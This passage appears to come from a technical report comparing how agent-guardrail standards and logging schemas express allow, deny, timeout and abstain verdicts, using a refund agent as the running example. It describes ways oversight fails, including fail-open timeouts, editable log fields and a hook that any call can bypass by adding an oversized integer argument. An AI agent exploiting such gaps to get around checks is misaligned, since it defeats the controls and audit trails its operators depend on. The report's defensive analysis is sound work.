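COAZ would detect some of the information loss described in the previous section. If a component removed the amount from the refund call before the gateway applied the mapping above, the gateway would find no `params.arguments.amount` and refuse to run the tool.

The protection depends on whoever writes the mapping. If the MCP server's author omits the amount, the gateway doesn't send it, so no policy can limit it. The draft recommends checking that a mapping is well formed and refers only to arguments that exist, but a mapping that omits the amount passes both checks.

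Mistakes are easy to make, even in the draft's own examples. The first sample mapping has no `context`, although the draft requires one and treats a missing required field as an error. A gateway that followed the rules would therefore refuse every call to the sample tool.

In another sample, the mapping for a money transfer sends the label "high" for amounts over 10,000 and "standard" for the rest. The decision point never receives the amount, so it can't enforce a $500 limit. The sample also puts this label beside the resource's type and identifier, but AuthZEN puts extra attributes under `properties`. Since AuthZEN requires receivers to ignore fields they don't recognise, a strict decision point would discard the label. These are mistakes in an early draft, but developers often start by copying the examples.

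The working group also had to decide which permission a request should check. In a March 2026 exchange preserved in OpenID Foundation's *Updated COAZ proposal* (2026), Julio Auto argued that COAZ suits an MCP server checking permissions on the resource behind a tool, rather than permission to call the tool. Auto thought the two checks had "distinct semantics". A shop may allow its agent to use the refund tool but not to refund order 118, yet approval in either check is returned as `true`.

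*Getting Cozy with COAZ* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026), published on 31 July, announced that the work had been reorganised into a general framework and a separate MCP binding. The binding has a default mapping for every MCP method, so a gateway can request a decision even if a tool's author wrote no mapping. The mapping syntax has also changed, and the February error codes may not be final. Both documents still have to become Implementer's Drafts and then final versions.

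In *MCP authorization standards*, Olivier (2026), a co-founder of the authorization company Cerbos, writes that the binding keeps the principle that a deny is a protocol error, and calls this "fail-closed by construction". The binding fails closed only where a component enforces it. According to the February draft, if nothing on the path reads the mapping, no AuthZEN check takes place, and access depends on whatever other controls exist. Olivier also writes that most implementers aren't yet considering how to attach obligations to a decision or withdraw a decision already in use.

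### Validators and mutators in MCP

COAZ helps a gateway consult a policy engine. MCP interceptors would cover a wider range of checks, including content filters. The proposal addresses what its working group calls an M × N problem, in which each of M clients needs a separate integration with each of N checks. An MCP server could list its checks the way it lists tools, and any client that supports the extension could call them.

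A validator inspects a message and decides whether it is acceptable. A mutator returns a changed version. For the $900 refund, a validator might reply:

```
{ "valid": false,
  "severity": "error",
  "messages": [{ "path": "arguments.amount",
                 "message": "Refunds must be under $500",
                 "severity": "error" }] }
```

WorkOS's *MCP interceptors* (2026) explains that only the severity `error` rejects a request, while `warn` and `info` let the call continue. An adapter that reads only the `valid` field and ignores severity could block a refund over a warning.

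The word "error" is also misleading here, because the validator worked and rejected the refund, which makes the reply above a deny in this report's terms. *chain* (2026), a package in the Go reference implementation, counts such results in a field named `Errors`. An operator who sees `Errors: 30` on a dashboard might look for a broken service, even though the checks worked and rejected 30 messages.

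The package gives a timeout its own status, `timeout`, instead of `validation_failed`, but it has no separate status for a check that crashes. These statuses belong to the Go SDK, not to the messages that clients and servers exchange, so another SDK could report the same outcomes differently.

A validator also has no return value for abstaining. The client calls a validator only for the message types that validator subscribes to, which avoids many irrelevant replies. But a validator that subscribes to all tool calls but has rules only for cancellations must still answer when the agent requests a refund. If it returns `valid: true`, that means only that it has no objection.

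### Audit mode and failOpen

The original proposal had a third type of interceptor, which only observed messages. *Updated SEP* (Degiorgio, 2026), an April revision, removed it and added two settings to the other two types. The first, `mode`, is either `enforce` or `audit`. In audit mode, a validator records violations without blocking messages, and a mutator computes a change without applying it. The second, `failOpen`, determines whether a message continues if the interceptor crashes or times out, and is false by default.

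Peder Holdgaard Pedersen, another of the working group's leads, preferred to keep the observer, arguing that the result of a validator or mutator is supposed to matter, so a mode where it has no effect is confusing. Degiorgio replied that an operator could try out a rule in audit mode and later enforce it by changing one field. With a separate observer type, the operator would have to change the interceptor even though its logic stayed the same. Degiorgio also wanted to avoid competing with OpenTelemetry, an established standard for monitoring data.

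The working group's current description has only the two types. Audit mode is the more useful design for a shop that wants to know how many refunds a new limit would stop, because the trial uses the same check that will later run. An adapter has to forward the mode with the result, as with any denial in observe mode, and here it must look up the mode in the interceptor's description.

The server that offers an interceptor includes both settings in its description, so a shop that relies on a vendor's fraud check should read the vendor's declared settings. In Degiorgio's example, an audit logger has `failOpen` set to true, which is reasonable there but would be a poor choice for the fraud check.

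### The order in which interceptors run

Validators run in parallel, and mutators run one after another. Before a message leaves, the mutators change it and then the validators check the result. When a message arrives, the validators check it first and then the mutators prepare it for use. Both orders are meant to validate data where it crosses from one party to another.

This order can change the outcome. Suppose a shop has a validator that rejects refunds over $500 and a mutator that cuts larger refunds to $500. If both run in the client before the call leaves, the mutator first reduces a $900 refund to $500, so the validator accepts it and the customer gets $500. If both run on the server when the call arrives, the validator rejects the $900 refund before the mutator can run, and the customer gets nothing.

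No validator on the server checks the call after the last mutator changes it, so a shop that rewrites calls there would need another check inside the refund tool.

Mutators run in order of a number called a priority hint, and those with the same number run in alphabetical order. This fixes the order of the $500 cap and the 10% restocking fee from the section on combining rules, but arbitrarily. If they have equal priority and are named `cap-refund` and `restocking-fee`, the cap runs first and the customer gets $450. If a programmer renames the cap `spending-cap`, the fee runs first and the customer gets $500.

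Degiorgio's revision also moved responsibility for running a chain of interceptors from the protocol to the software kits. The proposal still specifies the order in which they run, but each kit has to implement it. The revision also removed the detailed definitions of what an interceptor receives. MCP already defines the message for a tool call, but two vendors could describe the same language model request in different ways.

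Interceptors can also change the list of tools that a model receives. WorkOS reports a disagreement over whether to check each call to a dangerous tool or hide the tool so that planted instructions can't get the model to use it. Hiding the refund tool would keep the shop from paying a fraudulent $900 refund, but it would also block a legitimate $9 refund.

### Where the interceptor proposal stands

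The original proposal, SEP-1763, dates from November 2025. A SEP is a formal proposal to change MCP. According to MCP Hangar's *ADR-005* (2026), a design note from the makers of an MCP proxy, the issue closed on 22 April 2026 and pull request 2624, a refined version, replaced it. WorkOS still described the version with three types in July, so a developer following that article would have built an observer, a type the revision had dropped.

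The Model Context Protocol (MCP) charter of April 2026 names four leads for the working group, three from Bloomberg and one from Saxo Bank. The group decides on technical design by consensus, but MCP's core maintainers must approve any change to the specification.

The interceptor proposal had not been accepted by late November 2026. The working group's Model Context Protocol (MCP) page still listed an accepted SEP as a goal, and the official MCP index listed no interceptor proposal as accepted or final. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), published in August, set out five priority areas. None of their headings mentions interceptors, though "Agent identity and enterprise-ready security" could include related work.

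Developers can already experiment with interceptors, but the Go version described in *MCP Interceptors* (2026) includes its own copy of the MCP software kit because its developers had to add the new methods. Under the Model Context Protocol process, an accepted proposal becomes final only when its text, a reference implementation and a conformance test are complete. Such a test could show whether two kits run the cap and the fee in the same order.

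Even a final version of the proposal would leave some of the confusion unresolved. Bloomberg (2026), in slides presenting the proposal, cites Claude Code's hooks as evidence that the industry needs such controls, but the charter excludes how a particular client runs its own hooks. Vendor C's hook could still finish without output, and the meaning of that missing output would still depend on the coding agent.

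### Microsoft's five verdicts

Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* has the longest list of verdicts of the four efforts and attaches a duty to each. The host, which here means the software that runs the agent, calls a policy component at eight points: at startup, on input, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, on output and at shutdown. Each time, it sends a full description of the situation and receives one of these:

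- `allow`: the host may proceed.
- `warn`: the host may proceed while it records or displays a warning.
- `deny`: the host must block the action.
- `escalate`: the host must send the action to an approval service, or fail closed if there is none.
- `transform`: the host must use the changed version in place of the original.

These duties remove several of the ambiguities described earlier. If the verdict on the $900 refund is `escalate` and the shop has no approval service, the refund stops. If the verdict is `transform` with an amount of $500, a host that pays $900 has broken the specification. A host written only for allow and deny would still lack rules for the other three verdicts, so the benefit depends on hosts supporting all five.

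If the policy component fails, it returns `deny` with a reason reserved for such failures and makes no changes to the action. An older host will therefore stop the refund, and a newer one can read the reason and tell the customer to try again later. If an adapter forwards only `deny`, the host can't tell a component failure from a policy denial.

The specification has no verdict for abstention. It supports rules written for Open Policy Agent and Cedar, but whatever either engine returns when a rule is missing must become one of the five verdicts. The host can therefore detect a missing rule only if the accompanying reason indicates one.

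The policy component also keeps no state between calls. Given the same rules and inputs, it always returns the same verdict, which makes it easier to test. But it can enforce a cap on the total refunded for an order only if the host's description includes the earlier refunds.

### Two vocabularies in one toolkit

Microsoft includes the specification in its Agent Governance Toolkit and owns the toolkit's copy of the source code. That copy replaces the earlier version's "effects" with the `transform` verdict and adds settings for approval services. Two products could therefore both claim to support the specification and still describe a reduced refund differently.

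Another module of the same company's toolkit uses a different list of verdicts (allow, deny, requires approval and rate-limited), so verdicts have to be translated between the modules. "Requires approval" corresponds to `escalate`, but "rate-limited" has no counterpart among the five. If an adapter turns it into `deny`, the agent may tell the customer that the shop has refused the refund, when the agent only had to wait a minute. `transform` also has no counterpart in the second list. If an adapter turned it into "allow", the agent would pay the full $900.

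The specification is in public preview, and Microsoft warns that details may change before general release. IBM, KPMG, the agent framework company CrewAI and others endorse it on its page, and several call it a shared or open standard. The endorsements show that companies want such a standard, but not that two independent teams would implement it the same way. The toolkit does include a policy type called `test`, which returns fixed results for conformance tests.

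### Smaller efforts and individual drafts

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, also hosts drafts that anyone may submit. These include individual drafts proposing an External Verifier Contract, a format for CCS receipts and a way to express verification state. The IETF has not endorsed these three drafts, they have no formal standing in its standards process, and they expire after about six months unless their authors renew them. A vendor that advertises support for "an IETF draft" may mean a document that only its author has agreed to.

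ERC-8354, a proposal from the Ethereum blockchain community, has a separate verdict for "could not evaluate", whereas Microsoft's specification leaves that distinction to a reason field. If a fraud check can't be completed under ERC-8354, the receiver can tell from the verdict alone and retry, without searching an explanation for a reserved word.

The security non-profit OWASP has its own Agent Observability Standard, and AARM is another specification for checking agents' actions. Each additional schema helps the products that adopt it, but a vendor that wants to support them all needs another adapter.

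### The same outage in four formats

Suppose the shop's fraud service goes down while the agent is requesting the $900 refund. An AuthZEN decision point that depends on the service can return a 500, which a gateway using the February COAZ draft turns into error -32603. An interceptor stops the call unless its vendor set `failOpen` to true. Microsoft's policy component returns `deny` with its reserved reason.

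The meaning can still be lost if the shop connects these products. A programmer might put Microsoft's component behind an MCP validator and translate `deny` to `valid: false` with the severity `error`. Unless the programmer also copies the reserved reason into the message, the client cannot tell the result from an ordinary refusal.

The table compares the four efforts. The error codes in the COAZ column come from the February draft.

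| Question | AuthZEN 1.0 | COAZ | MCP interceptors | Agent Control Specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which verdicts exist? | True or false | AuthZEN's true or false | Valid or invalid with a severity, or a changed message | Allow, warn, deny, escalate, transform |
| What does an error become? | An HTTP error, but **false** within a batch | A protocol error, -32602 or -32603 | A stopped call, unless `failOpen` is true | **Deny** with a reserved reason |
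| What does an abstention become? | True or false | True or false | No separate value | One of the five verdicts |
| What must the receiver do? | Stop on false | Run the tool only if every decision is true | Stop on severity `error` and apply changes in order | Carry out the duty attached to the verdict |
| Who controls the text? | OpenID Foundation | OpenID Foundation | MCP working group and core maintainers | Microsoft |
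| What is its status? | **Final**, January 2026 | Draft, July 2026 | Draft, not accepted by late November 2026 | Public preview |
| Are there conformance tests? | None in the standard itself | None in the February draft | Required before it becomes final | A policy type for running them |

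## What verdict records can prove to auditors and overseers

An auditor may review an agent's verdicts months after it acted, with only the logs to go on. Suppose a customer complains that the shop never paid a $900 refund, and the only log entry about it is `refund, order 118, BLOCKED`. The auditor can't tell whether a rule forbade the refund, a check timed out, or the shop was only testing a rule and the refund went ahead anyway.

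### What a record needs

A more useful record could look like this:

```
{ "asked":      { "tool": "refund", "order": 118, "amount": 900 },
  "policy":     { "version": "refunds-14", "rule": "limit-500" },
  "mode":       "enforce",
  "evaluation": "completed",
  "decision":   "deny",
  "effect":     "not run" }
```

Each field rules out a different mistake.

| Missing field | How an auditor could go wrong |
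|---|---|
| What was asked | Takes an approval for $90 as an approval for $900 |
| Policy version | Judges the refund by today's $500 limit, although the limit was $1,000 that day |
| Mode | Counts a deny from a trial as a refund that the shop stopped |
| Whether the check completed | Takes a timeout for a refusal |
| Effect | Takes an "allow" as proof of payment, although the agent crashed before paying |

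The first field should hold the request as the check received it, because an argument can be lost before the request reaches the check, as Shaw's comparison of requests showed. The enforcement point or the refund tool has to report the last field, the effect, because the decision point has no information about what happens after it answers. That report needs an identifier that links it to the decision.

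According to Docker's *Record reference*, Docker's audit records include the ID of the policy and the name of the rule that matched, or `default-deny` if no rule matched. An auditor can therefore tell an explicit prohibition from a missing permission.

Keeping the full arguments may mean storing bank details for months. A company can instead store a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the data. Someone who still has the original call can confirm that it matches the record, but an auditor with only the hash can't read the amount from it.

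### Fifty blocks at two vendors

Two invented vendors, F and G, each checked 1,000 refund calls last month, and each vendor's log contains 50 blocks. Vendor F counts a timeout as a block, and vendor G counts it as a pass. If t calls timed out at a vendor, the share of its completed checks that ended in a refusal is

vendor F: (50 − t) / (1,000 − t)

vendor G: 50 / (1,000 − t)

| Timeouts at each vendor | Vendor F's refusal rate | Vendor G's refusal rate |
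|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 20 | 3.1% | 5.1% |
| 40 | **1.0%** | **5.2%** |
| 50 | 0% | 5.3% |

Vendor F's true rate could be between 0% and 5%. Vendor G's could be between 5% and 100%, because its log would look the same if 950 calls had timed out and it had refused every call it checked.

A dashboard that adds the two logs together shows 100 blocks in 2,000 calls, or 5%. But 40 calls timed out at each vendor, so only 1,920 checks were completed, and 60 of those were refusals, or 3.1%. If the shop paid every refund that vendor G passed, 40 refunds went out without that check, which the dashboard doesn't show.

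Month-to-month trends mislead too. Suppose both vendors have 100 timeouts the next month and their true refusal rates stay the same. Vendor F's blocks rise from 50 to about 109, while vendor G's fall to about 47. A manager could conclude that vendor F has become stricter and vendor G more lenient, even though both had the same outage.

Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, describes a similar problem with counts of tokens, the units of text that language models process, and advises developers to normalize them before they reach a dashboard. Normalizing block rates works only if the logs recorded timeouts separately. If vendor F's log contains 50 identical blocks, nobody can tell from it that only ten were refusals.

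### Recording the decision before answering

Even a well-designed record is useless if it goes missing. Many systems protect their logs with a hash chain, in which each record's hash also covers the hash of the record before it:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ∥ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the record, ∥ joins two pieces of data, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. If someone alters an old record, the later hashes no longer match. But if the newest records disappear, the rest of the chain still verifies because its hashes don't depend on the missing records.

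Shaw's decision point in *No Decision Without a Record*, which logs each decision before it answers, is designed to prevent this kind of loss. If it can't save the decision to its database, it returns status 503 ("service unavailable") instead, and the client fails open or closed as configured. A client that fails open also writes a "gap marker" to a local file to record that the call ran without a decision. Shaw tested five properties:

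1. Every decision that a client received has exactly one matching record.
2. No request has two decision records.
3. Every decision record belongs to a request that somebody sent.
4. The hash chain verifies.
5. In enforce mode with fail-closed, a call runs only after a recorded ALLOW. In observe mode with fail-open, every call that runs leaves a decision record or a gap marker.

For the first four, Shaw sent 155,946 requests in 70 runs, each with either no fault or one of 13 faults. The test client kept its own list of the answers it received, and a separate program compared that list with the chain. The program found no missing decisions, duplicates or records without a request, and every chain passed verification.

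Shaw also checked that the comparison could detect a loss. With the database set to confirm each save before the data was safely on disk, crashes destroyed seven decisions that clients had already received. Each of the five runs lost at least one decision, yet all five chains still verified.

The fifth property needed a test with a real tool function, and it held for all 17,810 calls, with or without a crash. But 65 calls had both a decision record and a gap marker, because the client stopped waiting and ran the call while the decision point was still working. An auditor who adds governed and ungoverned calls would count those 65 twice.

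These results are good evidence for the design but weak evidence about rare failures. Shaw points out that the results should be counted by fault rather than by request, and most faults occurred only five times. If a fault caused a decision to be lost 45% of the time, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no losses in five runs. Shaw also built both the system and the checker, ran everything on one laptop, and included no enforce-mode denials in the fault tests.

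### The cost of refusing to act without a record

At low load, the server took an average of 28.6 milliseconds to make a decision, including 12.9 milliseconds to save the record. For a task with 40 tool calls, saving the records adds about half a second.

The limit on volume matters more. Each customer organisation has one chain, and the decision point adds records to it one at a time. One customer could get about 58 decisions per second, with 99% of answers arriving within half a second. That is enough for roughly 5,000 such tasks an hour. A slow database connection sharply reduces the decision rate. When Shaw added 50 milliseconds of delay in each direction, clients sending 30 requests per second received only about one decision per second.

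The design also stops refunds when the database is down. Across all 70 runs, the decision point answered 29,166 requests with a 503, including some that the policy would have allowed. In one case the database saved an ALLOW just before it crashed, but the decision point never got the confirmation and returned a 503, so the log held an ALLOW that no client had received.

Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, a draft for its Agent Governance Toolkit, makes the opposite choice by requiring that logging never delay a decision. Events waiting for export go into a queue that holds 1,024 by default, and the software drops the oldest when the queue is full. After five failed exports in a row, it pauses exporting for 60 seconds. At 30 events per second, 1,800 events would arrive during that pause while refunds continued, and at least 776 would be lost unless another storage destination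 kept a copy.

The draft's hash chain also doesn't cover some information that an auditor needs. One of the draft's two record formats has optional fields for the policy version, a hash of the arguments and the approver's identity. Microsoft warns that someone could change these fields without breaking the chain, and plans to add them to the hash in version 1.1. The list of hashed fields also omits `policy_decision`, so unless the software copies the decision into a hashed field, someone could change "deny" to "allow" and the record would still pass verification.

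### What a signed receipt proves

A decision point can also sign a record and give the client a copy, called a receipt. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. Some of the individual IETF drafts propose formats for these receipts.

If vendor B signs a deny for the $900 refund, the shop can later prove that somebody with vendor B's key signed exactly that text. The signature doesn't prove that the text is accurate. The gateway may have sent an incomplete description of the refund, and the time comes from vendor B's own clock, which could be wrong. The signature also doesn't prove that the refund was stopped, because Owen's integration could store a valid receipt for the deny and still pay the $900.

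Receipts also can't prove that none are missing, because an agent that bypasses the guardrail check leaves no receipt. Shaw quotes an IETF draft as saying that "no check of records can answer" whether every relevant action produced a record.

Receipts can reveal missing records that a hash chain doesn't, provided that somebody other than the issuer keeps them. Suppose the shop has a receipt for record 1,207, but the chain that vendor B gives the auditor ends at 1,203. The chain passes verification, yet the receipt proves that at least one later record existed. The auditor still wouldn't know whether vendor B deleted it or lost it in a crash.

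A vendor may also sign a receipt before the record is written to disk. Shaw describes a prototype by a researcher named Beshane whose receipts show whether the record was on disk at signing. On one machine, the prototype handled 27,193 records per second when it kept them in memory first, but only about 242 when it waited for the disk each time. Vendors therefore have a strong incentive not to wait, and a receipt that doesn't show whether they did could outlast its record.

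### Blocked, allowed, observed and failed in two logging schemas

An organization with several vendors needs their records in one format, and two existing schemas are the obvious candidates. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) gives security logs a common structure. OpenTelemetry, the monitoring standard, has conventions for generative AI that describe each model call or tool call as a "span", a record of one operation from start to finish.

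OCSF is more mature than OpenTelemetry's AI conventions. AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support* dates version 1.8.0 to 16 March 2026, and lmodel's *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF)* lists a development version of 1.9.0. OpenTelemetry moved its AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) reports that they had no official release as of 21 August.

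OCSF describes an outcome with two fields, an action and a more specific disposition. The values below come from *Security control*, a reference page for OCSF 1.7.0 from the security data company Tenzir. The last column is from Kubernetes' *Observability in Agentic Networking*, a proposal that adds fields because OpenTelemetry doesn't define any for the results of permission checks.

| Outcome | OCSF 1.7.0 | OpenTelemetry's AI conventions | Kubernetes proposal |
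|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | `Denied`, with `Blocked` or `Unauthorized` | No agreed field | Action `deny`, check `success` |
| Allowed | `Allowed` | No agreed field | Action `allow`, check `success` |
| Observed only | `Observed`, with `Alert`, `Logged` or `Count` | No agreed field | No separate value |
| Check failed | `Error`, with no set action | A general error type | Check `failure`, plus the action taken |

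OCSF can distinguish an outage from a refusal if vendors use its fields carefully. A vendor could log a timeout that stopped a refund as `Denied` with `Error`, and one that let it through as `Allowed` with `Error`. But `Error` covers any fault in processing the request, so it doesn't show whether the guardrail or the refund tool failed. The closest value for an abstention is `No Action`, which the schema gives as an example under `Allowed`. The schema recommends both fields but doesn't require them, so a valid event can omit the verdict.

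Older data needs separate treatment because the version 1.1.0 text of Tenzir's *Security control* defines `Allowed` and `Denied` but not `Observed`. A chart that covers both that version and the newer one could show a jump in observed calls when only the schema had changed.

OWASP's *AOS tracing with OCSF* maps agents' tool calls to OCSF, but its examples don't use either field. They put the tool call's details in a block named `unmapped`, and one gives the status `Success` to a query that ran. Two vendors could follow this mapping and still record a refused refund differently.

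The Kubernetes proposal separates the decision from whether the check worked, and it marks refusals that no explicit rule caused. But its sample trace, in which the gateway refuses an agent's attempt to delete customer data, is still confusing. The check's outcome is `success` because the check completed, but the same span has the status `ERROR`, and a separate audit entry gives the outcome as `failure`. An operator who counts `ERROR` spans would treat every refusal as a fault.

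OpenTelemetry's conventions offer only approximate substitutes. Its registry of fields, *Gen AI*, includes an evaluation label with `pass` and `fail` among its examples. A vendor could use this label for guardrails, but `fail` might then mean either that the refund failed the check or that the check itself failed. In *OTEP*, the user eeee2345 proposed a field with the values allow, block, warn and ask, but no value for a check that itself failed. The user closed the proposal in May 2026 after a maintainer redirected the discussion to the AI repository.

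Vendors have added their own fields. NVIDIA sets `rail.stop` on a guardrail's span. In a Microsoft sample, a program opens the span with the decision set to `ALLOW`, runs the guardrail and then changes the decision to `DENY`. If the guardrail crashed before the change, the span could still show `ALLOW` even though the guardrail never returned that decision. The JavaScript version of Microsoft's library can record an error separately, so an auditor would have to check for errors before trusting any `ALLOW`.

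Field names may also change while the conventions are in development. Fngi (2026), in *Day 29｜展望：OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進*, warns that a dashboard filtering on an old name can silently miss data after a software update. A drop in blocks might then mean only that a vendor had renamed a field.

### What the rules ask for

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring records of this kind. According to Shaw, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically, and the companies that provide or use them must keep the logs for at least six months. A 2026 amendment moved the deadline for high-risk systems to December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. A refund agent is probably not high-risk.

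The Act requires logs that make a system's operation traceable, but it doesn't define a guardrail verdict or require a company to separate denials from errors. Vendor F and vendor G could both record events automatically and still produce block rates that aren't comparable.

Article 14 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have human overseers who can disregard or override the system's output and stop the system. A log with the status "approved" is weak evidence of human oversight, since software can also give approvals. According to TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader*, OpenTelemetry's conventions have no field for a person's approval and no way to link that approval to the action it authorised. A company that relied on these conventions alone would have trouble proving that a manager had approved $900 and not $90.

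The American measures apply to companies that develop the most advanced AI models, not to shops that use agents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires incident reports within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* by The Paypers (November 2026). A refused refund wouldn't count as such an incident. But if an agent caused a critical safety incident, investigators would need to know whether its guardrails had allowed the action, failed or never run.

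Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Outside auditors may start sooner under a voluntary White House accord. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

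As these sources describe them, none of the American measures defines a verdict, although the accord's control standards could still do so. Even without a definition, auditors can find out what a company's block rate means by switching off one guardrail in a test system, sending the system 100 harmless refund requests and checking how many appear in the log as blocked.

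## Is a shared verdict contract needed? The argument premise by premise

The case for a verdict contract has five premises:

1. Companies mix checks from several vendors.
2. The vendors' verdicts differ in ways that the messages don't reveal.
3. Because of these differences, some actions run that a check should have stopped, or run without a record.
4. A company can't fix this well enough on its own.
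5. Vendors would adopt a shared contract, and receivers would obey it.

The first three premises describe a problem, the fourth rules out easier remedies, and the fifth is a prediction that the proposed remedy would work. If a premise holds only in part, it supports a smaller contract.

### Do companies mix vendors?

Microsoft invites customers who build agents in Copilot Studio to connect a security check of their choice, an approach it calls "bring your own protection". Before each tool call, the agent sends the details to an outside web service, which replies "allow" or "block". The customer can use Microsoft Defender, write a service or buy one from another security company. Palo Alto Networks' *Configure SaaS Agent Security as an External Threat Detection System* explains how to connect one such product, and Zenity publishes similar instructions for its own. A shop that builds its refund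 agent in Copilot Studio and buys the check from Zenity already depends on the two vendors agreeing about what "block" means.

It is harder to tell how common this is. Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) reports that most of the organizations it surveyed use several agent platforms, but Zenity commissioned the survey. Microsoft reports that its customers were combining classifiers, validations and custom checks, but it said so while announcing a product to replace them. Frontier's *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026) lists 46 vendor families and offers in AI governance, which shows how much choice buyers have but not how many products a typical buyer runs.

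One good objection is that the mix of products may be temporary. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in March that security buyers are moving towards single platforms and that the case for buying the best product in each category is fading. Another good one is that many companies have no checks to mix, and they need one before they need a standard for its verdicts. In Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), a survey that carries the security vendor Netskope's brand, only 23% of organizations said they enforce AI security at the point of action. Another 31% rely mainly on written policies, and 11% have no controls.

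Buying everything from one company doesn't guarantee one vocabulary for verdicts, though. Frontier warns buyers that "a common screen does not prove a common policy model". Microsoft's Agent Control Specification has five verdicts, while Copilot Studio accepts only true or false. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* uses BLOCK, SANITIZE and LOG for suspicious tool responses, and PENDING, APPROVED and DENIED for approvals.

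The premise therefore holds for many of the companies that check agents' actions, though companies that do so may still be a minority. It depends on how many separately designed components handle a verdict, and even a company that uses a single vendor can have several.

### Do the messages hide the differences?

This premise has the strongest support. The silent hook and the DENY with an empty policy list are both valid replies, and each has two documented or plausible readings. Other products return other replies with the same ambiguity.

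ABSTAIN in *FinVerify*, for example, can mean that a rule is missing, that a check couldn't finish, or that a learned model reported a problem, which the framework doesn't count as proof of a violation. An operator who sees ABSTAIN on a refund could therefore be looking at a suspected fraud.

The log shows the same word, *deny*, whether a check ran before or after the action. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* distinguishes a denial before the action, which prevents it, from a denial afterwards, which only withholds the result. If a check denies a refund after the tool has run, the customer still has the $900, but the agent doesn't get the confirmation.

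Copilot Studio's documentation describes *block* in two ways. The page for developers of outside checks says the agent skips the tool. The page for administrators says the agent stops processing and tells the user their message was blocked. In the first case, the agent could still offer the customer a replacement lamp.

Some differences never reach the model. A survey of MCP clients, *MCP tool results · field-visibility survey*, found that 10 of 18 forward only the text of a tool's reply and drop the structured field. If a server puts its verdict in that field, the agent may not receive it.

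Vendors document their verdicts, so reading the manual is often enough without a shared contract. A second field frequently settles what the first leaves open, as when Cedar lists errors next to its decision. But manuals can conflict. Microsoft tells developers of outside checks that the agent treats a reply slower than 1,000 milliseconds as "allow". Its page for administrators describes a setting that can change this to "block", followed by a note that the tool runs if no decision arrives within a second. The note probably describes the default, but a security vendor and its customer could read different pages and expect different behaviour.

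Vendors also hide differences on purpose. PayPal's gateway returns the same 404 for a model that doesn't exist and for one the caller isn't allowed to use, so that callers can't discover restricted models. That is a sound reason to keep the explanation from an agent, but not from the operator, and the gateway records the actual cause in its logs.

### Do the differences cause harm?

Researchers have shown that they can. Shaw traced the hook's failure to contact its decision point to integer arguments of 2⁵³ (about nine quadrillion) or more. The hook couldn't write such a number in its standard format, so it treated the input as too large. With the default fail-open setting, an agent could get any call past the policy by adding one such number to its arguments, and only the coding agent's own permission process might still stop it.

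*The Last Human Gate* (2026) describes a similar error in an experiment on automated governance, where a placeholder in the final step silently supplied an approval. Weng and colleagues found fail-open handling in 30 of 40 open-source agent systems, which suggests that such faults are common in code.

Copilot Studio's one-second limit shows how a small mismatch can add up. Suppose a company's agents make 200,000 tool calls a month, and an outside check answers within a second 99.5% of the time. With the default setting, about 1,000 calls run without a verdict. The security vendor's log may contain a decision for each of them, and some may be "block".

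None of the studies covered here traces a real loss to one component misreading another's verdict. Weng and colleagues traced a possible attack route for only a minority of the weaknesses they found. A sceptic can fairly argue that missing checks and poor detection cause far more harm than misread verdicts.

There may be few known cases of this kind of harm partly because it is hard to find afterwards. If a log records a timeout as "allowed", an investigator has no reason to suspect a timeout. But this difficulty isn't evidence that there are many cases. The claim about unrecorded actions is better supported than the claim about unsafe ones, because several documented products merge errors with ordinary decisions by design.

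### Are adapters enough?

Instead of relying on a shared contract, each company could translate its vendors' verdicts itself. PayPal provides the best support for this approach. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway between PayPal's software and more than 100 language models from several providers. The gateway serves over 12,000 developers and added a median of 4 milliseconds per request in a benchmark of its core path.

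Its engineers avoided writing a converter for every pair of formats. Each format has one translator to and from a common internal format, so five formats need 5 translators instead of 5 × 4 = 20 converters. They also asked of every component what happens to the request if it breaks, and wrote down the answers:

| Failure | What PayPal's gateway does |
|---|---|
| The access policy can't be evaluated | Denies the request |
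| The spending policy can't be evaluated | Denies in enforce mode, only logs in shadow (observe) mode |
| The data-protection check can't finish | Doesn't send the request |
| The metrics service is down | Lets traffic continue |
| A policy update fails to load | Keeps the last working version |

PayPal's gateway supports the case for a contract as much as it undermines it. Two parts of the gateway, written in different programming languages, share one machine-readable file of agreed names and values. Tests on both sides fail if either drifts from the file, and neither side may reinterpret a value it doesn't recognise. Sasidharan and colleagues credit this with removing a class of integration bugs that otherwise appeared only in end-to-end tests. PayPal solved the problem by writing a contract, which it could do because it controls both sides.

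A shop that buys its checks controls its own adapter but not the vendor's replies, and the adapter can't recover information the vendor left out. If a vendor sends the same reply for a refusal and a timeout, even a well-written adapter will return the same result for both. The adapter could query the vendor's status page, but it would still be guessing whether a particular refund was refused or the check timed out.

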